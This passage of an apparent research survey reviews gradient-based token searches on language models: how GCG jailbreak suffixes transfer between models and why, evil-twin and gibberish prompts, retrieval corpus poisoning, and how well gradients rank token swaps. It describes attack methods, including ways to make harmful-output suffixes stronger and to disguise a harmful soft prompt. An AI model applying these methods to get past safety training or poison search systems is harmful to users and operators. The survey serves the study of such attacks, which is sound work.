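Angell and colleagues also looked for what makes two models vulnerable to the same attacks. They gave 20 open models 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's internal vector for each one. For every instruction they listed the 100 others with the nearest vectors, and compared these lists between two models:

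$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs in either model}}.$$

If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Each model then received 10,329 attack messages, most of which did not come from token searches, and gave ten replies to each. Transfer between very similar models was always good, meaning that an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Between dissimilar models, it was sometimes good and sometimes poor. Similarity therefore seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The similarity could come from shared data or from imitation, and this result doesn't show which.

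The remaining explanation is shared artifacts in the training data. It has the best support on SNLI, where counting words in the training data is enough to find triggers. For RoBERTa, the 2022 researchers note that many of their triggers consist of button labels and scraps of code, and conclude that these came from badly cleaned web pages. That doesn't explain the transfer to BERT very well, since BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books. A direct test would be to remove the suspected material, retrain, and see whether the triggers stop working on every model. This is feasible for a classifier but very expensive for a large language model.

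### Strong sources and weak targets

Transfer also depends on direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) made 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four chat models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, which was hard to break, worked fairly often on Qwen 2.5 3B, which was easy to break, but suffixes from Qwen rarely worked on Llama.

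The paper traces this to the refusal direction $\mathbf{v}$, the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful and on harmless requests. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the state after a request alone and $\mathbf{a}'$ the state after the request and a suffix. The suffix's push is

$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{v},$$

which is large when the suffix moves the model far from refusing. Across 990,000 combinations per model, the push was the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on a request it wasn't made for, except on Vicuna, where the request's own position mattered more. On Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21, and on Llama 3.2 by about 3. Similarity in meaning between the two requests predicted little.

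For suffixes that moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the push again predicted success, with a factor of about 4. In the other direction there were too few successes to analyse. A plausible explanation is that a suffix must push hard to break Llama, the more resistant model, and is then more than strong enough for Qwen, while a suffix that barely works on Qwen is too weak for Llama. These measurements are only correlations, though. To test for causes, the researchers reworded requests so that they lay closer to the refusal direction. The attacks then failed more often, but the effect was small, with correlations of −0.08 and −0.18.

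*Snare* (2026) is consistent with this reading. Of the suffixes made on three open source models, those made on Llama 3 8B transferred best to models of other designs, including closed ones. Llama 3 8B had been one of the hardest models to break with GCG in the 2026 comparison of defences.

*Snare* also tested how little change it takes to stop transfer. The researchers made a defended version of each model with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Suffixes from one version almost never worked on the other, even though the two shared their design and nearly all their weights. The extra weights were trained to distort the gradient search, so an ordinary update to a model may not have the same effect.

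## Prompts that are nonsense to people and work on models (2021 to 2026)

Token searches find strings that look random to people, but models respond to them differently from random strings. According to *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024), a chat model typically objects that a random string of tokens makes no sense, but a searched string that looks just as meaningless can make the same model write one particular sentence about a footballer. Some researchers have concluded that models understand such strings in a way that people can't.

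"The model understands the prompt" could mean any of four things:

- The model gives the same replies, with the same probabilities, as it gives to some ordinary prompt.
- Single tokens contribute what they would in ordinary text, so that changing a place name in the prompt changes the place in the reply.
- The model can use the information in the string for a new purpose, such as answering a question that played no part in the search.
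- The model's internal state develops as it does for ordinary text.

### Matching the replies to an ordinary prompt

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, tested whether gibberish can draw the same replies as an ordinary prompt. They gave Vicuna a plain instruction, such as a request to describe how stars form, and collected 100 replies. They then used GCG to search for the token sequence that made those replies most probable, which they call an evil twin. The evil twin of the request about stars reads roughly "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect".

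To compare a twin $p$ with the original prompt $p^*$, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p)\big].$$

Here $r$ is a reply the model samples after the original prompt, and the bracket measures how much less probable that reply is after $p$. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time after the original prompt and 60% of the time after $p$, and otherwise answers "no". The divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. It is zero only if the two prompts give every reply the same probability. Only the second term in the bracket depends on $p$, so the search minimizes the usual loss with the 100 replies as target texts.

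The twin of the request about stars had a divergence of 4.4. Melamed and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the 100 replies and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. It proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. By geometric average, a reply was about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. The divergence depends on the exact wording of whole replies, so a sensible question with nearly the same meaning as the original can have a higher divergence than gibberish.

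Across 100 instructions, a search beat GPT-4's suggested prompt 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens and 92% of the time when it started from GPT-4's suggestion. The original prompt beat the twins found by search in almost every case, so they imitate it closely but are not equivalent to it.

The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues sent 100 twins from Vicuna to 14 models, including Vicuna itself, and had GPT-4 rate how well each response answered the original instruction. The share of responses with the top rating was 71% on Vicuna, 75% on Google's Gemini Pro, 62% on GPT-4 and 36% on Claude 3 Haiku. The searches started from readable prompts suggested by GPT-4, so some useful words may have remained in the twins. A high rating is also easier to get than a low divergence, since a model that picks out the topic can often give a good answer.

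### Forcing a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou set a harder task, in which the model had to write one exact sentence. They took 200 texts from each of four sources and ran GCG for 1,000 steps with a 20-token prompt. The table shows how often the model's reply contained the exact text.

| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Company emails | Harmful texts from AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
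| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Short targets were much easier to produce. When the target had at most 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 71% on Llama 2 7B. With more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%. Targets from sources with a lower average perplexity were also easier, although the pattern was not clear for individual texts. When the target was a random string of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time.

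Harmful texts were the easiest targets on all four models. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety training doesn't cover inputs so unlike ordinary language. That is plausible, but the harmful texts also had low perplexity, which may have masked some of the resistance the training produced.

Whether the search works also depends on what a model has learned. For 60 sentences about the Harry Potter books, it succeeded 66% of the time on Llama 2 and 36% of the time on a version trained to forget the books. Gibberish prompts can't make a model write every text, and they work best for text to which the model already gives a fairly high probability.

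### Changing the tokens or their order

Most of these prompts break easily. Deleting or replacing one random token made more than 70% of Cherepanova and Zou's successful prompts fail, and removing the punctuation made 97% fail. Their test is strict because it counts a reply with one changed word as a failure.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) made 208 ten-token prompts, each of which led Pythia-6.9B, an open model without chat training, to produce a particular continuation. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts and still get exactly the same continuation. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a prompt may contain a useless token even if deleting a random one usually stops it from working.

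Studies of word order in prompts seem to conflict. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) ran AutoPrompt on RoBERTa for two entailment datasets. On one, shuffling the ten prompt tokens cut accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%, while shuffling a hand-written prompt cut it only from 95.1% to 92.7%. They conclude that AutoPrompt's prompts rely more on order. But they had trained the model's weights along with the hand-written prompt, and accuracy was still 94.6% after they deleted that prompt. Since the model barely relied on the hand-written prompt, the comparison is almost no evidence about natural prompts in general. On the other dataset, AutoPrompt scored 37.7%, barely better than guessing among three labels, so shuffling could not lower its accuracy much.

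Melamed and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing both kinds of prompt on the same unchanged model. They shuffled each original and its twin many times and used the divergence to measure which one's replies changed more.

| Model | Share of pairs in which the natural prompt was more sensitive to order |
|---|---|
| Pythia, seven sizes | 100% |
| Phi-2 | 97% |
| Gemma 2B, chat version | 63% to 84% |
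| Vicuna-7B | 39% to 52% |
| Mistral-7B, chat version | 25% |

The ranges cover searches from two different starting points. Chat training may explain part of the pattern, since a chat model can often answer a request whose words are out of order, while a model that only continues text gets a very different text to continue. Gemma doesn't fit this explanation well. Whether searched prompts depend on word order varies by model. Most of the SQuAD triggers kept much of their effect in some orders and lost it in others.

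When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens in gibberish and natural prompts, the replies to both bore little resemblance to the original continuations. Replies to shuffled gibberish scored an average BLEU of 3 out of 100 against the original continuation, or 6 if the last token stayed in place. Replies to shuffled natural prompts, which the researchers had first cut to their essential tokens, scored 2, or 3 with the last token in place. The order of the tokens in the gibberish therefore matters, even though it has no grammar.

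### Nearby text

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* proposes that a trigger acts as a stand-in for the texts it was made to elicit. The paper represents each sentence by the average of GPT-2's last-layer vectors, a list of 768 numbers. It then shortens these lists with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. The GPT-2 trigger lay closer to the racist statements used in its search, and to other racist texts, than to sentences about climate change or friendly sentences about the same racial groups. This result held when UMAP reduced the vectors to anything from 3 to 250 numbers.

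This is weak evidence for an explanation. The distances come from the reduced vectors, and the authors urge caution about the reduction. GPT-2 also uses its last layer to predict the next token, so texts that lead to similar continuations should have similar vectors there whatever the cause. The vectors may be close only because the trigger works, which would not explain why it works.

The same paper also tested the trigger's four words in all 24 possible orders. Six orders still led to coherent racist text, and in 5 of those the name of the racial group came last. When the researchers tried 100 random English words in the last place, only 5 led to offensive text. The trigger's effect evidently depends largely on the group's name, an ordinary word used in its ordinary sense.

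### Leftover words

Many searched prompts contain recognizable pieces of the text they imitate. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil" and most of "two ways". Cherepanova and Zou's prompts contained about 2 tokens of the target text on average, and prompts with more target tokens were not significantly more successful. Prompts can also be relevant without copying the target. Those for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets, and those for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title".

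Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each token in turn with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Only about 3% of the replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, there was a real but slight tendency for the new token to be closer in meaning to the new word (59% of the time, compared with 48% for the old token).

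The last token matters most. Few of the neighbouring token pairs inside the gibberish occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by the last token and the first token of the continuation is about as common as pairs in ordinary text. Rakotonirina and colleagues found a similar pattern in natural prompts. They could delete an average of 61% of a prompt's tokens without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the hardest to remove. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some tokens contribute their ordinary meaning, but not that all of them do, and the tokens don't combine as words do in a sentence.

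### Rare tokens

A third explanation is that the search finds tokens that were rare in a model's training text, where its behaviour is least predictable. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, checked this on two models whose training text they had, Pythia-1.4B and a small model trained on children's stories. The prompts found by search used rarer tokens than the natural ones. They suggest that a model learns rare tokens poorly, which may give those tokens a stronger signal during the search.

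But most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and nothing in the search rewards common ones, so even a random choice would produce mostly rare tokens. A comparison with random prompts of the same length would show whether the search favours rare tokens. In a partial test from the earlier work on evil twins, Melamed and colleagues removed the roughly 15,000 of Vicuna's 32,000 tokens that did not occur in a collection of English text. The twins became no worse and contained fewer odd characters. Strange tokens may help a search, but they evidently aren't necessary for Vicuna's twins.

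### Using the content for something else

A model that gives the right reply to a string may not be able to do anything else with it. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a sentence, added exclamation marks, and ran a GCG-style search until two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could translate the result back into the original sentence. They then gave the garbled text to various models with a question in plain English.

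One set of questions was about invented people and companies, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other was 100 easy maths problems. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Models | Questions | Original text | Shuffled words | Searched text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two used in the search | Invented facts | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Five others | Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
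| The two used in the search | Maths problems | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Five others | Maths problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The five other models include GPT-4o, which answered 88% of the questions about invented facts. The searched text did much better than the shuffled control, which contains all the original words, so the search added something that several models could use. The search helped much less on the maths problems, where a model has to work out what each number refers to.

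The garbled text still contains many of the original words. When Duan and colleagues barred the search from using them, the results were much worse. They acknowledge this limitation, which suggests that "language" overstates what they found. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a model can recover facts from a badly damaged sentence if enough of its words remain.

They also trained models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers after garbling the instructions. GPT-4o compared these models' outputs with those of models trained on the plain instructions, and preferred the garbled-instruction models 49.7% of the time on average. But all the answers were in normal English, and a model can learn a good deal from answers alone. On a mixed set of benchmarks, Llama 3 8B scored 55.7% after training on plain instructions, 54.7% on garbled ones and 51.6% on empty ones. The gap between garbled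 and empty instructions was wider for the 70B version, which scored 76.0%, 74.8% and 63.1% respectively. This is better evidence that the model learned something from the garbled instructions.

### Different states, similar replies

There is little evidence that models process gibberish the same way as ordinary text. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* reports that a simple classifier could tell prompts found by search from natural ones using only a few numbers from the model's internal state. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) compared hand-written prompts, token prompts found by search and soft prompts. It found fairly deep differences at every stage of processing, and suggests that models have by chance developed a separate pathway for ill-formed text.

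But a difference that a classifier can detect need not affect the replies. When Melamed, McCabe and Huang set the most distinctive numbers to zero, this did about equal harm to natural and searched prompts in most layers. They had expected searched prompts to depend more on those numbers. Different internal states can thus lead to much the same output, as the small divergences of evil twins also imply. The attention study explains more specifically how GCG suffixes work on chat models.

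### Prompts whose words contradict their effect

A soft prompt can work well for a task even when its nearest tokens spell out an unrelated text. *Prompt Waywardness* trained soft prompts on GPT-2 Large for five classification tasks, with a penalty for moving away from the embeddings of a chosen text. The 62 chosen texts were all unrelated to the tasks and included instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On average, accuracy fell by less than 2% relative to an unrestricted soft prompt, while the nearest tokens reproduced almost the whole chosen text. With one soft prompt, the model sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although the prompt read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

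Choosing a text that described the task didn't help. Accuracy fell by 1.6% on average, compared with 1.5% for the unrelated texts. A soft prompt can work even when its nearest words have nothing to do with the task, because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token and a deep model can respond very differently to two of them. Someone could therefore create a soft prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly but whose nearest words read as a harmless instruction.

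This result doesn't carry over to a sequence found by GCG or AutoPrompt, where every vector is exactly the embedding of its token.

### Gibberish written without gradients

Some researchers have found nonsense prompts that work without using gradients. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters prompts and keeps the best. The gibberish prompts it found matched or beat those from leading prompt optimizers on several tasks.

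Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, used a language model to write prompts unrelated to the task, scored them on training questions, and had the model rewrite the best ones. Most were readable English about a persona or a ritual. They also asked for prompts made mostly of digits, punctuation and meaningless letter clusters, with just enough English to specify the answer format. They tested these on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, aiming in one case to raise accuracy and in another to make the model always choose option A.

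| Model | Accuracy, best standard prompt | Accuracy, readable unrelated prompt | Accuracy, gibberish | Chose A, direct command | Chose A, readable unrelated prompt | Chose A, gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% | 51.1% | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% | 63.3% | 63.9% | 38.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 71.1% | 69.7% | 52.6% |
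| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% | 92.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

For Llama and OLMo, the table uses higher-scoring standard prompts from the paper's main results instead of the standard scores in its comparison with gibberish (28.9% and 25.6%). Guessing gives 25%, and the scores are consistent with a test of only 90 questions, so most differences among the three smaller models could be chance. The clear gain is on the 27B model, where gibberish beat the best standard prompt by 14 points. The gibberish prompts kept their English formatting instructions, so some of that gain may come from the instructions rather than the meaningless tokens.

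Gibberish did worse at forcing option A. On the 27B model it got that answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for readable prompts on themes such as being first. This doesn't establish Batorski and colleagues' conclusion that such specific steering strictly requires coherent language, because the gibberish they tested was written by a language model. GCG searches on Llama 2 and Vicuna had already forced far more specific outputs with unreadable strings.

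## How accurate the gradient's ranking of swaps is (2019 to 2026)

Some searches find working gibberish prompts without a gradient, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributes to searches that use one. The gradient measures the slope of the loss at the current token's embedding, and most replacement tokens have embeddings far from that one.

### What the estimate leaves out

Let $d = e_b - e_a$ be the step from the current token's embedding to the new one. For a smooth loss, the exact change is

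$$L(e_b) - L(e_a) = d \cdot \nabla_e L(e_a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H(\xi)\, d.$$

The first term is the first-order estimate, and the second is the remainder that the estimate leaves out. $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change, and $\xi$ is a point on the straight line between the two embeddings. If the curvature along that line never exceeds $M$, the size of the remainder is at most $M\|d\|^2/2$. A token twice as far away in the same direction gets twice the estimate, but the error can be four times as large.

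The earlier example had the current token at (0, 0) and a gradient of (−2, −1). Suppose the true loss is

$$L(x, y) = 5 - 2x - y + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2,$$

which has that gradient at (0, 0).

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change | Remainder | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | (0, 3) | −3 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | +0.125 | −1.375 |

On the way to B, the loss falls from 5 until $y = 1$, then rises to 6.5. A search that always takes the top-ranked swap would choose B and increase the loss. If it instead computed the actual loss for the top two swaps, B and A, it would choose A and lower the loss to 3.

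In any direction that lowers the loss, the dot product's estimate of the fall grows in proportion to a token's distance from the current one, without limit. More distant tokens in that direction therefore rank higher, but the actual loss can't keep falling at the same rate. Cross-entropy, for example, never goes below zero, so any estimated fall larger than the current loss must be wrong.

An attacker who knew $M$ could correct for this by adding the worst-case error, $M\|d\|^2/2$, to each estimate. In the example $M$ is 1, and the scores become −1.5 for A, −1.25 for C and +1.5 for B, which is the true order. The projection method with a step size of $1/M$ applies the same distance penalty. For a language model, $M$ is unknown and probably varies from place to place, so researchers have tried other remedies.

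### Longer shortlists

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with the true ranking in attacks that plant passages in search systems. The gradient's first choice was the best swap 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. With a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, the paper's example size, a random guess would be among the ten best about once in 3,250 tries.

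Checking a longer shortlist exactly makes up for much of the error in the gradient's ranking, as the 2019 test on a sentiment classifier showed. Wallace and colleagues kept their shortlists to 100 tokens or fewer because they had few graphics cards, and suspected that longer ones would have worked better.

Results also depend on how the exact checks are divided among positions. Su and colleagues compared two ways of dividing 150 checks per step on a 30-token passage. HotFlip, in the form used for this task, checks the 150 top-ranked tokens at one random position, while their version checks the top five at each of the 30 positions. On a retrieval model called ANCE, a single planted passage built with their version appeared among the top 20 results for 80.92% of test questions, 15.24 percentage points more than with HotFlip. This would be expected if the best swaps cluster near the top of the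 ranking, as GCG's lead over AutoPrompt also suggests. But their version also avoids repeating checks that have already failed, so the ranking may not explain the whole gain.

### Slopes from several places

Jones and colleagues measure the slope in more than one place. At each position, their search, ARCA, tries several random tokens $v_1, \ldots, v_k$, computes the gradient at each, and ranks a candidate $b$ by the average

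$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_b \cdot \nabla_e L(e_{v_j}).$$

In the example, the gradient at any point is $(-2,\, y-1)$. If the random tokens are A, B and C, the average gradient is about (−2, 0.17). The scores are −2 for A, −0.92 for C and +0.5 for B, which is again the true order.

This works because the gradient at the starting point predicts the effect of a long jump poorly. When the curvature is constant, as it is here, the exact change equals the step times the gradient halfway along it. For B, the halfway gradient is (−2, 0.5), which gives +1.5. Finding a separate halfway gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take far too much computation, but an average gradient over random tokens at least describes the region the jumps cross.

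ARCA found prompts for twice as many toxic three-token outputs as AutoPrompt. Jones and colleagues credit this to averaging gradients over random tokens, because ARCA's exact term for output tokens makes no difference when the output is fixed. They also searched for prompts that made a model name each of the 100 US senators. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. When the prompts could contain only lowercase tokens, the rates were 55% and 30%. On the larger GPT-J, ARCA led by 8 percentage points with any tokens and by 15 with only lowercase tokens. Averaging over more random tokens takes more arithmetic, although a program can compute all the gradients in a single batch.

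### Staying close to the current token

The gradient's estimate has little error for short steps, so another remedy is to consider only tokens with nearby embeddings. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this to find glitch tokens, which a model can't reliably repeat when asked, typically because they were rare in its training text. It searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next. At each step, it takes the 32 tokens with embeddings nearest to the current token's, estimates the uncertainty for each from one gradient, and tests the eight with the highest estimates. It then moves to the one with the highest actual uncertainty.

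GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens among the first 2,000 tested, averaged across ten models. Magikarp, an earlier method that picks candidates from patterns in the embeddings and needs no search, found 886. GlitchMiner found clearly fewer when its search was not limited to nearby tokens, and its results generally got worse as the neighbourhood grew.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the first-order estimate becomes less accurate with distance. That fits the mathematics, but their test doesn't rule out another explanation. Earlier work they cite found that glitch tokens cluster together in the embedding table, so searching near one glitch token would help find others even if the estimate were perfect at any distance.

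### Which swaps help

The most detailed measurement of the ranking is in *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025), which searched for short texts that strongly activate internal features of Gemma 2 2B. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal state that a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network, has learned to pick out. Some features respond to a single word and others to a subject such as magnets. The search has no target text, and its loss is the negative of the feature's activation.

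For each of 50 features, Cardoso and colleagues revisited two earlier GCG runs, the best and the worst of six. At each step, they drew 64 new swaps from the gradient's 1,024 top-ranked tokens and another 64 from tokens to which the model gave high probability at that position. They measured which swaps raised the feature's activation.

Helpful swaps came almost evenly from all 1,024 ranks of the gradient's shortlist, so a token near the bottom was about as likely to help as one near the top. However, the largest gains came disproportionately from the top ranks.

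The even spread applies only inside the shortlist, which holds less than 1% of the vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the gradient more often ranked the helpful ones highly. The gradient can therefore separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but it can't reliably rank the promising ones.

The gradient estimate also has consistent biases. It underrates punctuation and formatting tokens and overrates certain common ones. Among the helpful tokens suggested by the model, many had very good gradient ranks, but another group, mostly punctuation and formatting, had the very worst. A longer shortlist hardly helps with the underrated tokens, because they are at the far end of the ranking.

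### Runs that end in different places

GCG draws the swaps it checks at random, so two runs from the same starting text can take different paths. Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from each of two starting texts on 50 features, most of them hard. The median gap between the best and worst final activations was 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text.

The starting text also mattered. Starting from text the model had written led to higher activations than starting from a string of random tokens in 62% of cases. That figure may be slightly too high, because these two texts had been chosen as the best and worst of six in an earlier test that included the same features.

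Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, found an even wider spread on a single neuron in Pythia-12B. Across 60 random starts of a GCG-based search, the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Phrases such as "for example" account for almost all of the neuron's activations above 5, but not its weaker ones. A researcher who saw only a run that ended at 2.4 could easily misjudge what the neuron does.

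Wallace and colleagues had seen much less variation, with several random starts reaching similar final losses. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since many words can push a film review toward "negative", while a narrow feature may respond to only one token in the vocabulary.

Part of the problem is that these searches change one token at a time. Suppose a feature responds only to "hot dog" and the prompt contains "red cat". Changing only "red" to "hot" or only "cat" to "dog" doesn't help, so a search that keeps only improvements can get stuck. A more accurate estimate for single swaps would not solve this. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) points out, for a related sampling method, that a linear approximation can't account for interactions between several changes.

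Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty would keep the search out of such dead ends. They added one to GCG at four weights from 0.3 to 9, and heavier weights lowered activations. Three raters judged how clearly the texts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to, and a penalty of weight 1 barely changed their ratings. For plain GCG, texts with higher activations tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.645), so the unclear texts were often failed searches rather than gibberish that strongly activated the feature.

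Thompson and colleagues show the trade-off for a simpler target, making "dog" Pythia's most likely next token. With a prompt perplexity of 91, the raw score for "dog" was 0.97 above that of the next-best token. A lead of 4.62 required a prompt perplexity of 18,840.

### Searching without a gradient

Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG with BEAST, a beam search that builds a text from left to right. At each step, BEAST extends its best texts with tokens that have high probability under the model, measures the activation and keeps the best of the new texts. It needs no backward pass, because a single forward pass both scores a text and gives the probabilities for its next token.

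GCG reached a higher activation on 56.4% of 486 features and BEAST on 43.6%. With the reported settings, GCG checked at most 9,600 candidate texts per feature and computed 300 gradients, while BEAST could check about 41,000 texts, though most were shorter. GCG did slightly better with under a quarter of the checks, but the gradient is only part of the reason, because BEAST also can't revise a token once it has added it.

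The two methods failed on different features. GCG did better in the model's early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. Cardoso and colleagues propose ADAPT, which starts with a beam search and then divides its steps equally between gradient-ranked swaps and swaps suggested by the model. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of features and BEAST on 84.0%. They didn't test ADAPT without the gradient steps, so it isn't known how much of the improvement comes from those steps.

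### Recovering a known input

A search may fail to find a trigger or an activating text because none exists. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, avoided this problem by giving a model an input and then trying to recover it from the output. Their main test used 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens on a model with 33 million weights, trained on children's stories. They ran one version of the search with the model's scores for all 50,257 possible next tokens and another with only 25 tokens of output text.

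Skapars and colleagues' own method, SODA, runs gradient descent on blends of tokens, as GBDA does. It also pulls the scores that set the blends toward zero at each step and restarts periodically. They gave GCG and ARCA budgets of about 490,700 model runs each, so that the longest runs of those two methods would take about as long as SODA's.

| Method | What the search adjusts | Whole input recovered, from scores | Tokens in the right place, from scores | Whole input recovered, from text |
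|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | blends of tokens | 79.5% | 83.8% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | embeddings, rounded at each step | 14.1% | 17.7% | 0.9% |
| GCG | real tokens | 11.8% | 29.1% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | real tokens | 10.1% | 15.9% | 1.6% |

ARCA did no better than GCG in this test, even though it averages its estimate. The two also choose positions differently, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. GCG put more tokens in the right place than PEZ but recovered fewer whole inputs, so it often stopped with an input only partly recovered.

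GCG computes one gradient and then runs the model 700 times to check swaps, while SODA computes a new gradient at every step, for up to 100,000 steps. SODA found every two-token input within 1,000 steps, out of about 2.5 billion possible pairs. Continuous search alone isn't enough, though. Plain gradient descent on the embeddings recovered only 24.6% of inputs, and removing any one of SODA's three main refinements cut its success rate to between 20.0% and 45.5%.

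SODA's lead also depends on how much of the output it has access to. From text alone, it recovered only 3.6% of inputs, because many inputs can produce the same text. On chat models, where the attacker tries to elicit a particular text, continuous searches have done much worse than GCG.

### What a gradient is worth

Ranking every possible swap with one gradient takes about as much compute as a few model runs, so even a noisy ranking is worth having. The ranking is most useful for narrowing the vocabulary to a shortlist. Checking the shortlisted swaps exactly usually takes most of the compute.

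Computing gradients takes up a larger share of the search time when the loss averages over many texts, because each text needs its own backward pass. In their study of planted passages, Li and colleagues found that HotFlip spent most of its time accumulating gradients over pairs of queries and passages. Their faster version cut the time per passage from 4 hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware.

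For a related problem, there is a proof of how much accuracy the shortcut can cost. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, used the same first-order estimate to draw random samples from distributions over discrete values. Compared with a sampler that calculates every possible change exactly, theirs is at least $c$ times as efficient per step, where

$$c = e^{-\frac{1}{2} M D^2},$$

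$M$ limits how fast the gradient can change, and $D$ is the length of the longest jump. The same two quantities limit the remainder.

In the paper's example, a grid of on-off switches that weakly influence their neighbours, $M$ is at most 0.8 and $D$ is 1, so $c$ is 0.67. The gradient-based sampler is therefore at most a third less efficient per step than the exact sampler, which needs a separate evaluation for every switch. If the influence between neighbours were five times as strong, $c$ would fall to 0.14, but on a grid of 1,000 switches the gradient-based sampler would still need much less computation overall.

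No such guarantee exists for a token search on a language model, because nobody has a useful bound on the model's curvature. The measurements on Gemma 2 suggest that the model's own predictions are a good second source of candidates. They require no backward pass and include some of the punctuation and formatting tokens that the gradient ranks last.
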